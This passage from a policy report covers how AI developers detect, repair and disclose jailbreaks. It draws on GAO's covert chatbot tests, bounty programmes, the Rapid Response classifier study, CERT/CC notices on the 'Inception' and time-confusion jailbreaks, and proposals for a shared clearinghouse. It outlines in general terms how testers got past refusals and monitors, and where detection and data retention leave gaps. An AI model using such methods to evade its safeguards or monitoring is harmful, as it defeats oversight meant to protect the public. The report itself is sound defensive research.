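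Known material is generally easier to detect than new material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against known abuse material, and 13% from a classifier that looks for new material. This may be because known files are more common. Still, monitoring teams generally find it easier to search for a published jailbreak prompt than to recognise one that nobody has seen before.

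### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators got Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks, two with a homemade bomb and two on the electrical grid. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts, taken from published research, failed on all four systems, so they improvised with common techniques until they succeeded.

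The tests offer rare outside evidence of what developers notice. All four systems reacted at some point by refusing, removing material or suspending an account, but the investigators worked around those reactions. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, but GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. Monitoring may therefore have caught between one and three of the four tests, in each case after the investigators already had their plan.

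A next-day response is fast compared with the cases that lasted for weeks. It would stop a month-long weapons project almost as soon as it began, but it came too late for a plan that took less than 12 hours. Suspending an account also doesn't show that anyone identified the user's technique, which the developer needs to know to fix the vulnerability.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that three fell short of its current policy. As Brinsa points out, almost every answer passes when graded separately, yet GAO judged that the conversation as a whole contained a workable plan. By OpenAI's count, a monitor that checks one answer at a time would have had only three chances to flag this user, while one that checks whole conversations could have detected that someone was assembling a target, a method and a date.

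ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO tested each of the four systems only once and didn't disclose which company produced which result. Four tests are too few to establish how often monitoring works. The companies told GAO that they use several layers of protection and had improved them since the spring. GAO gave them its findings on request, so if they later blocked the techniques, an outside report may have been the reason.

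### Does monitoring lead to earlier discovery?

Monitoring clearly speeds up the discovery of attacks that nobody would report. Nobody involved in the distillation campaigns or the ShinyHunters intrusions was going to report them to Anthropic. Monitoring can also help when researchers are looking for the same jailbreak. An attacker who makes three harmful requests a day, each with a 1% chance of detection, will go undetected for an average of 33 days. If researchers take an average of 30 days to find the jailbreak, and the two searches are independent, the first warning will come an average of about 16 days after the attack starts.

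If the monitor can't recognise the technique, the wait is 30 days again. As in the March example, an alert can shorten the exposure window but not prevent it.

Monitoring also shows which accounts are using the jailbreak, so the developer can close them while engineers work on a fix. This may not gain much time. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator was back within days. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

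#### Banning the people who would report

Good monitoring can also delay discovery by shutting out independent researchers, whose requests look like an attacker's. If monitoring detects 10% of harmful requests and each detection leads to a ban, about half of them will lose their accounts by their seventh harmful request, but some of the successful attacks in Anthropic's bounties took 30 to 100 hours to develop. The developer can study what a banned researcher had tried, but unfinished attempts are less useful than a report that explains a working method.

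Anthropic's enforcement figures suggest that it bans many accounts by mistake. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. About 398,000 people appealed, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 of those bans, or roughly 11%. The true number of mistakes could be much higher because most bans were never appealed, although spammers and fraudsters have little reason to appeal. The figures don't include separate counts of bans that concerned jailbreaks or bans of researchers.

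A safe harbour that covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits would reduce this problem, but developers should still monitor the people it protects. One attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted.

#### What bounties can do that monitoring can't

A bounty can test safeguards before release, when there is no public traffic to monitor. It can also find techniques that look innocent. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to fix flawed code, a common request from programmers, so a monitor would have had little reason to flag it. Anthropic's account of the episode begins with Amazon's report and mentions no earlier warning from Anthropic's own monitoring.

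Testing and traffic monitoring work better together. Developers can use a tester's report to decide what to look for in their stored conversations, and an attack found in traffic may show that a bounty covers the wrong attacks. A bounty limited to weapons, for instance, would have revealed nothing about the companies extracting Claude's reasoning.

Bounty testers could also measure how well the monitoring works. A developer could ask some of them to attack the live product from unmarked accounts, much as GAO did, and count how many its monitoring team notices. If the team noticed none of 30 testers, its true detection rate would probably be below 10%. This test would estimate the developer's chance of catching someone with a new technique, which replaying old attacks can't do. The testers would need a guarantee that they could get their accounts back, and the developer would have to keep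 the monitoring team from knowing which accounts were theirs.

### Retention, privacy and traffic nobody can see

A developer can review conversations offline only if it keeps them, so Anthropic requires Fable 5 conversations to be kept for 30 days. SC Media reports that the rule applies to business customers and also covers Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability.

Businesses have good reasons to object to Anthropic storing their conversations. A law firm or hospital may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their files. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that organisations in regulated industries need to know exactly what Anthropic keeps before they use these models for sensitive work. Hackers could steal stored conversations, and governments can demand them. Anthropic acknowledges on its enforcement page that official data requests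 may include the content of conversations.

A 30-day retention period is also too short for some investigations. If an attacker makes one harmful request a day and each has a 1% chance of detection, half of these attackers will still be undetected on day 69. By then, the developer will have deleted the first 39 days of evidence. Keeping everything for longer would expose every customer's data to catch a few slow attackers. It seems more reasonable to delete most conversations on schedule and keep only the flagged ones for longer, though this doesn't help with attacks that the classifiers missed.

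Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company does not store their conversations. Live classifiers can still block their requests, but staff have nothing to review afterwards. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic's investigators learned a lot about the platform partly because its developers also used Claude through ordinary accounts and resellers. After the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements.

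Anthropic concluded from these cases that it can't offer its most capable biology models safely without keeping some data and checking who its users are. The company has an interest in defending an unpopular policy, but the evidence supports the policy at least for resellers, whose customers Anthropic can't see. The case is weaker for a vetted hospital that uses the model only for its own staff. A developer could reasonably offer zero data retention to customers like that and refuse it to anyone who resells access.

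Clio was designed to let analysts learn from summaries of conversations without reading the conversations themselves, but *CLIOPATRA* shows that these summaries can still leak private information. *Clio* also acknowledges that a summary could expose something sensitive about a whole community even if it identifies nobody in it. Anthropic runs audits to check that Clio's privacy protections work.

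Threat investigations sometimes deliberately examine particular groups. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its staff have also seen data from people who didn't know they were using Claude and had never agreed to share their data with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. One of those customers exposed working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies.

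Of these methods, only watching forums works for an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. A company that hosts the model for paying customers could monitor them, but nobody can monitor a person who runs it at home. Strict monitoring of hosted models may push attackers towards models that no one is watching. After the bans, the chikungunya platform's developers changed their service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, so Anthropic could see how the developers redirected the questions, but not the other models' answers.

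## From a finding to a working fix

After learning of a jailbreak from a report or an alert, a developer has to choose a repair. It can close an account within minutes, but retraining the model may take months. The quickest repairs usually block the least, so the developer often needs one to hold attackers off while its engineers work on a better one.

### Kinds of repair

The speeds in this table are rough, and they leave out the time needed to confirm the jailbreak.

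| Repair | Speed | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | Minutes | One account | Some innocent users lose access |
| Block a pattern | Hours | Prompts with the same wording or layout | People who quote the prompt get blocked too |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The technique and many variations on it | More refusals of innocent requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Possibly a whole family of techniques | Unrelated behaviour may change |
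| Withdraw a feature or model | Minutes, once someone decides | Everything that depends on it | Every user loses it |

Banning an account leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool may not have Claude accounts for Anthropic to ban. If Anthropic bans the seller's accounts, the seller can open new ones, and the tool will work again as long as the jailbreak does.

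A pattern filter is a rule that searches incoming text for particular wording. It needs no training, so engineers can write one on the day they confirm a report. In the March example, the developer confirmed the jailbreak on April 2 and released a fix on April 16. A filter added on April 3, 13 days before the fix, would have blocked prompts copied word for word from the forum post. It would not have stopped anyone who reworded the prompt, and it might have blocked a journalist who pasted the prompt into the chat to ask what it did.

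Retraining a classifier takes longer, partly because staff have to decide what it should block. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier, its staff rewrote the rules behind it and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful research. The process took several weeks. Anthropic had time to be careful because it was trying to stop blocking harmless questions, and nobody was exploiting a flaw. In an emergency, a developer could skip some of the consultation but would probably block more innocent users.

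If the developer retrained the main model, as Davies suggested, the model would refuse even if a request got past the classifiers. But retraining can change how a model answers unrelated questions, so the developer has to test it again from the start.

Fixing some weaknesses requires rearranging the safeguards. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that findings by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, led Anthropic to change the architecture of its classifier system in 2025 as well as to improve particular filters.

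Developers can switch off a product as quickly as they can ban an account, but most would do so only as a last resort because it would disrupt every other user. They can reduce the disruption by disabling only part of the product. If a jailbreak is dangerous only when the model can browse the web, for example, the developer could turn off browsing and leave the rest running.

### Training a classifier from one example

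In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers plan for fast repair instead of relying on an unbreakable defence. They pointed out that people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. They also measured how much a developer could block after seeing only a few examples of an attack.

The method depends on turning one example into many. A language model reads a successful jailbreak, summarises how it works and writes new prompts in the same style that ask for other harmful things. The researchers generated 1,000 such prompts for each of six published techniques. They combined these with harmless requests and used them to build five defences:

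- a set of search patterns, which a language model wrote and refined until they caught the attacks without catching harmless prompts;
- a retrained classifier that reads each request before the main model does;
- a simpler statistical classifier that works on numerical summaries of prompts;
- the original classifier, shown the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a request;
- extra text, added to the end of every user's prompt, that is meant to neutralise the attack.

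They tested the defences on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, using two sets of attacks. One set used the same six techniques to make new harmful requests, and the other used altered versions of those techniques to imitate an attacker who adapts.

The retrained classifier did best. After training on one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6% on average and of the altered ones by 93.6%. The search patterns also cut the success rate of the familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but did much worse on the altered versions. This supports using a pattern filter only until a new classifier is ready.

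After retraining on the original examples alone, the classifier still let through about 12% of attacks across both test sets. With 1,000 generated prompts per technique, it let through about 1.3%. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the prompts cut the success rate by only about 40%, and the improvement was uneven. A developer can therefore improve its classifier a lot from a single good report, mostly by spending more computing time.

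These percentages are reductions from the original success rate, and the remaining success rate can still matter. Suppose an attack used to work 80% of the time. After a 99.6% reduction, it works about 0.3% of the time, and someone who tries twenty times has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries are independent. For an attacker who notices the fix and adapts, the reduction is 93.6%. The attack then works about 5% of the time, and the chance of success over twenty tries is about 65%.

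#### Limits of the experiment

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, which the researchers had adjusted to keep its refusal rate steady. But they trained and tested it on ordinary requests from the same collection, and they acknowledge that this probably helped. The collection's compilers had also filtered out inappropriate content, so it presumably contained few borderline requests, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons.

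Six techniques is also a small number. If each repair made a classifier refuse another 0.01% of ordinary traffic, a hundred repairs would add one percentage point, twenty times the total refusal rate of Anthropic's best published system. Developers would need to retrain from time to time to remove refusals that no longer serve a purpose, as Anthropic did for biology.

The researchers chose the altered techniques themselves, but a real attacker would look for whatever the new classifier misses. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know how a developer makes its repairs might design attacks to evade them. They also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. That assumption was doubtful for Amazon's technique, which looked like ordinary programming.

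The researchers recommend fast repair mainly for harms that require many exchanges. They add that whether a repair comes in time depends largely on what people first use a new jailbreak for. If people start by getting the model to swear, the developer may notice and repair the flaw before anyone asks about weapons.

Developers and safety researchers have since planned for fast repair, as with OpenAI's rapid response team and the safety case described earlier. Anthropic's best-documented repair so far is its fix to Fable 5.

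### How long the Fable 5 repair took

Eighteen days passed between Fable 5's suspension and the end of the government's controls. Anthropic has not said when in that time it trained the new classifier. It also spent part of the time reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and CAISI tested the new safeguards. The repair therefore took at most eighteen days after the suspension, and the training itself was probably much quicker.

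The suspension had already stopped attackers from using the jailbreak, so each extra day of repair only prolonged the loss of access for Anthropic's customers. When a developer keeps a model online during a repair, each extra day gives attackers more time to use the jailbreak.

The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use Amazon's technique. If 1% still got through, someone who tried it on 100 pieces of code would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the information that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A failure rate below 1% seems acceptable for a technique this minor, but it would be too high for one that produced nerve agent recipes.

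When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own comparison. So a user who repeated Amazon's experiment might still get much the same answer from the older model. The classifier reduces the danger only for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't.

Fable 5 was already strict before the extra refusals of harmless coding requests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, before the model's suspension independent testers could not fully evaluate it because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

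Classifiers can be expensive to run, too. The Decoder reported that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers needed too much computing power. A developer that responds to each jailbreak by adding another classifier would soon have a slower and more expensive product.

Anthropic plans to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait before someone reads a report. If staff work only office hours, a report that arrives at 6pm on a Friday waits 63 hours, until 9am on Monday. Saving that time matters little if the repair takes 18 days, but a lot if a pattern filter can stop most of the attacks within an hour. Anthropic hasn't said whether the preliminary measures it plans for the most severe jailbreaks would include such filters.

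### A repair within one business day

OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities much faster in 2025. CAISI had found them in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. Whittaker reports that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

However, this attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent. It needed both, so OpenAI could have stopped it by fixing the software, without making the agent any harder to hijack. Engineers can often fix such flaws in a day, so the case is poor evidence of how quickly OpenAI could block a jailbreak that relies on wording alone.

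When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards for biology, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. Whittaker doesn't say how long the repairs took.

Developers may still be able to use the same approach against some jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works only in very long conversations, for instance, a temporary limit on their length would stop it while engineers retrain the classifier.

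### When a jailbreak counts as fixed

The researcher David Kuszmar made the earlier complaint about jailbreaks that Anthropic had marked "resolved". His article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), describes techniques that worked on nearly all the major language models. According to iGuRu.gr, the one he retried on Claude in late 2026 was "Inception", which relies on fictional scenarios. He says even the most basic blacklist should have blocked the prompts, which he had not changed.

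Inception was already known. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits Kuszmar with reporting it and records that CERT notified Anthropic on March 6, 2025. If he is right, the technique still worked more than a year and a half later.

The CERT notice doesn't show whether Anthropic ever fixed it. The summary says that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the entry for Anthropic lists the status of both as "unknown" and contains no statement from the company. The notice also names the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the affected services, yet its entry for DeepSeek gives the status for Inception as "not affected". DeepSeek's statement called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, so "not affected" may have meant only that DeepSeek did not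 regard it as a vulnerability.

What happened at Anthropic has several plausible explanations. The company may never have blocked the prompts, or it may have blocked them on its 2025 models and a later model or classifier let them through again. Staff may also have tested the prompts too few times. If a jailbreak works on 20% of tries, five tries in a row will all fail 33% of the time, and an employee could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

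Or Anthropic may have decided that the answers weren't dangerous enough to justify a fix. CERT rated both jailbreaks as low severity on their own, and some of what Kuszmar obtained, such as recipes for petrol bombs, is easy to find elsewhere. He also reports getting advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons, which sounds far worse, though the danger depends on how detailed the advice was. If Anthropic did decide that, "resolved" was a misleading label.

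A more useful label would show the finder what the developer had done, such as "closed without a change" or "blocked on Fable 5, tested June 28". Both are short enough for a database, and a finder who later saw the jailbreak working could use the label to tell whether something had gone wrong.

#### How much testing is enough

Staff should first repeat the original prompts, then try reworded versions and other harmful subjects. They should also test every product that offers the model, since a fix in the chatbot may not cover the version that businesses build into their own software. Older models need testing too if customers still use them.

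Each test needs many tries because the models' answers vary. If *n* tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by the calculation used earlier for bounties. A developer therefore needs about 300 failed tries in a row to support a claim that it blocks a technique at least 99% of the time. Anthropic announced the 99% figure for Fable 5 without giving the number of tries.

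The test prompts should also differ from those used to train the repair. A classifier may learn to recognise the exact prompts it was trained on and miss others, so testing it on those prompts would make it look better than it is. *Rapid Response* avoided this by using different harmful requests for training and testing.

#### Testing again after every change

A developer's own updates can break a fix. A new model may respond to an old jailbreak that its predecessor ignored, and a classifier retrained to block fewer harmless requests may let a known jailbreak through. After Anthropic relaxed its biology classifier, it confirmed that harmful requests still generally triggered the classifier. That check was necessary, but a classifier can block a plain request and still miss the same request in disguise, so developers also need to rerun old jailbreaks, as OpenAI does in its regression tests.

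This need not be expensive. A developer with 500 jailbreaks on file and six models in use would need 900,000 queries to try each jailbreak 300 times on each model. Bounty testers sent almost that many to a single version of Anthropic's classifiers, and a script could send the developer's queries automatically. Automated graders will make some mistakes, so staff would need to check the apparent successes by hand. The developer would also have to guard the collection, because a thief could try every jailbreak in it on other companies' models.

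Outsiders can check the developer's own tests. Anthropic has promised to give the US government the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. The person who found the jailbreak is another obvious tester, since they often know best how to vary it. The developer could tell them when the fix goes live, ask them to try again and promise not to ban their account for it. If Anthropic had done this with Kuszmar after releasing each new model, it could have learned from him privately that Inception still worked.

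## Passing a jailbreak on to other developers and governments

A developer that fixes a jailbreak protects only its own models. The same technique often works on other companies' models, because developers train them on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. If the finder tells only one company, attackers can keep using the jailbreak on other vulnerable models.

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a warning about two jailbreak techniques. The first was Inception, which Kuszmar later said still worked on Claude. It got past the safeguards of eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second worked on all but Meta AI. An attacker could use almost the same wording on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. CERT/CC did not publish how often either technique succeeded.

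Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models and the finder tells only one of the companies. If each of the other three takes an average of 30 days to discover it independently, the last of them will learn of it after an average of 55 days. An attacker needs only one vulnerable model, so the danger lasts until every company has fixed the jailbreak. If the finder told all four on the same day, the danger would last only as long as the slowest repair.

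### How a neutral coordinator works

Software companies face the same problem when many products share a flawed component, and they often leave it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. If CERT/CC takes on a case, it tries to contact the company and starts planning a public notice, typically for 45 days later. If the company replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a fix, and helps warn other companies whose products depend on the flawed one.

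Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. This gives companies a reason to act on reports they would rather ignore. CERT/CC can publish earlier if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the threat is especially serious. It credits the finder unless the finder objects.

Publishing an unfixed weapons jailbreak on schedule would be dangerous. CERT/CC's exception for especially serious threats could prevent this if its staff recognise the danger.

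#### Two cases from 2025

CERT/CC has handled at least two jailbreak cases this way. The earlier one began in November 2024, when Kuszmar found that he could get ChatGPT to answer forbidden questions by confusing it about the year. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which relays his interview with the news site BleepingComputer, OpenAI referred him to the bounty platform Bugcrowd. The FBI and other US agencies showed no interest. He and BleepingComputer tried OpenAI again without success. He then went to CERT/CC, which got through to OpenAI.

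CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024 of the jailbreak described in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), and published the report 45 days later, on January 30. When CERT/CC staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies but still answered it, several times in a row.

OpenAI thanked Kuszmar, and the notice states that the company had mitigated the flaw. But heise online reports that after OpenAI's reply, BleepingComputer could still use the jailbreak with a few small changes, so getting a company's attention through a coordinator doesn't guarantee that its fix will work.

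The Inception case was harder because CERT/CC had to contact many companies. It notified most of them on March 6, 2025, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on March 18 and did not notify X, which the notice lists as the company behind Grok, until April 8. That left X 17 days to confirm the jailbreak and fix it. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the companies contacted.

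The list contains a statement from DeepSeek and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. The list may be incomplete, so the missing statements don't necessarily show widespread indifference. In the earlier case, the equivalent list shows no statement from OpenAI, even though the notice itself quotes an OpenAI spokesperson. The notice on Inception also mentions statements from "various affected vendors", so some companies may have replied by another route.

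Both notices describe the techniques in enough detail for a reader to experiment with them. This probably did little harm in the Inception case, because CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low severity and had given most companies weeks to respond. For a jailbreak that produced usable weapons instructions, a notice would have to leave out the method and list only the affected models and the date of the fix.

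### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers had heard of CERT/CC, which limits how many people the coordinator can help. Their tool, FLARE-AI, lets someone who finds a flaw write one report and send it to several organisations.

Eight of the 12 reporting systems compared coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report. However, three of those eight are security channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which generally don't accept jailbreaks. The forms ranged from seven fields at OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Short forms are easier to fill in but often omit what engineers need. If the finder writes only "Claude", for instance, engineers can't tell which version it was, or whether the finder used it on the website or inside another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked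 whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which greatly affects how fast a team must work.

Between June and August 2025 the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a simple form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The researchers' compromise has eight steps and up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory.

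The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Later steps cover the affected systems and the details of the flaw, and the last ones generate the report and suggest where to send it. The finder can download the report without sending it to anyone, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and public databases.

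Finders need to choose carefully whom they tell. If each organisation that receives a jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it, sending it to six developers carries about a 6% risk of a leak, and sending it to 20 organisations about 18%. The people who run a public incident database have no use for a working weapons jailbreak, so finders should report it to them only after the fix, without the prompts.

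FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of each report on a central server, so a thief can't steal the whole collection from it. But somebody else then has to check whether the recipients act. CERT/CC's staff do this for the reports sent to them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that these reports enter VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. CERT/CC's experts review them with the university's AI security response team and, if a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for software vulnerabilities, so that companies know they are discussing the same problem.

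From November 17, 2026, anyone who wants the US cybersecurity agency CISA to act on a report must submit it through a separate new platform, VINCE-NT, according to a notice on CERT/CC's website. A report that FLARE-AI sends to the older system may therefore reach CERT/CC but not CISA.

There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI speeds up repairs. In trials, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found before. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. The trials showed that people could use the form, but Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, which they leave to future work. A better form would not have helped Barton-Cooper, whose detailed email to xAI got only an automated response.

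### Sharing between rival companies

Developers can also warn each other directly. Since March 2025 they have had a formal way to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that every member company signed the agreement. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as known attackers, and worrying new abilities in the models.

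Competitors that exchange confidential information risk breaking antitrust law and may worry about revealing trade secrets. The Forum designed its procedures to deal with both problems. Under such an agreement, a company's engineers can pass on a jailbreak without first asking lawyers to negotiate terms with each rival.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories" (collections of jailbreaks) through the channel, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. It gave no figures for how many jailbreaks they had shared, how soon after discovery, or how many led to a fix. A company could fit this description by sharing a year-old collection, which would do nothing for users exposed in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

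Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Forum's account could still be accurate, since private exchanges leave no public trace, but outsiders can't verify it.

The Forum's membership is a clearer limitation. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six members in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inception also worked on models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, so a warning that stayed within the Forum would have missed three of the eight affected services. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. American members may be reluctant to send a Chinese rival jailbreaks that still work, but DeepSeek's users and their potential victims need protection too. A neutral coordinator can pass on the warning even if the companies don't trust each other.

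If a bug bounty's NDA stops the finder from warning another developer, the developer that received the report can still share it through the Forum, but doesn't have to.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would combine the jobs now split between these bodies. The table lists its four functions, each beside the nearest existing arrangement.

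| Function | What the clearinghouse would do | Nearest arrangement today |
|---|---|---|
| Take in reports | Accept them all year from users and researchers whose identity it has checked | FLARE-AI and CERT/CC |
| Grade them | Apply one severity scale, with outside specialists checking the model's answers | Each developer grades its own |
| Coordinate the fix | Tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo | CERT/CC, and the Frontier Model Forum for its members |
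| Reward and publish | Pay and credit finders, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took | Separate bounties, with few published results |

The last function would add the most, because outsiders currently can't compare how quickly companies fix jailbreaks. So a company that takes three months faces no more embarrassment than one that takes three days.

#### Who would pay

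In the proposal, participating developers fund the bounties together, which could cost them less than paying separately. If a jailbreak worked on models from four companies, a $50,000 reward split equally would cost each company $12,500. With separate bounties, all four might pay in full for the same discovery.

The clearinghouse would have to warn even developers that refuse to contribute, because withholding a warning would endanger the public. Those developers would therefore get the main benefit for free. Charging each company according to the number of jailbreaks found in its models would reward good safeguards, but it would also give companies with weak safeguards a reason to stay out. An annual fee based on revenue, which would also fund the finders' rewards, seems more workable.

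Money from developers could also compromise the grading, since a clearinghouse that upset its biggest funder might lose a large part of its budget. Contributions fixed for several years would reduce that pressure. Government funding would avoid it, but would expose the clearinghouse to political pressure.

#### Who could hold live jailbreaks

A collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a tempting target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues raise the same concern about any central store of unfixed flaws. A break-in at the clearinghouse could expose jailbreaks for every developer's models, rather than for just one developer's.

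The clearinghouse could limit the damage by storing little data. Once every affected developer had confirmed a fix, it could delete the full prompts and keep only a general description, the grade and the dates. It would need to keep dangerous answers only until a specialist had checked them.

However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would mean storing many attacks for a long time. Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest a safer method. A developer can generate a thousand training prompts from one successful example, so the clearinghouse could send each company the example and let it build its own dataset.

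The government process that CNAS proposes would give most of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The NSA has experience guarding secrets, and its staff could assess a cyberattack better than most non-profits. But it also spies on foreign computer systems, so a jailbreak that still worked on a Chinese company's model might be useful to it. Foreign developers would have reason to doubt that it would warn them promptly. CNAS's plan provides for sharing within the US government, but doesn't explicitly require officials to warn each developer whose model proved vulnerable.

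#### Why developers might accept outside grading

A developer that hands over grading can no longer grade an embarrassing jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a less drastic first step for existing programmes. The developer would grade each report itself, but the finder could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

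Outside grading would also benefit developers. They would hear about jailbreaks found on rivals' models, and people would be more likely to believe them when they gave a jailbreak a low grade. A quick second opinion from a body that neither side controlled might have shortened the dispute over Fable 5, although officials could have ignored it.

Published jailbreak counts could be unfair to companies that pay well and welcome testers, because these companies will have more jailbreaks on record than companies that nobody tests. The clearinghouse should therefore publish an estimate of the testing effort beside each count and give more prominence to repair times, which depend less on how many people are testing.

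Developers seem readier to accept common standards when they help to write them. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a shared system for rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to use. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It isn't clear whether that body would deal with jailbreak reports.

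### When governments have to be told

Most sharing with governments is voluntary. Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a developer that briefs an agency on early results from its own red-teaming, on agreed terms. It argues that companies need clearer legal protections before they will share freely. Anthropic's experience in June shows why they might hesitate, since a report of one modest jailbreak made two of its products unavailable for weeks. Anthropic still promised to share information more closely with the US government when it brought Fable 5 back.

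Carnegie Mellon University also mentions recent federal initiatives that call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to better coordinate finding, confirming and fixing AI vulnerabilities. These calls don't by themselves oblige developers to report anything. The university expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to feed reports into such a clearinghouse.

Compulsory incident reporting, as the Frontier Model Forum defines it, happens after an incident, within a set time, and usually goes one way, from the company to an authority. The main rules for frontier developers all follow this pattern.

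| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a harmless jailbreak count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably not |

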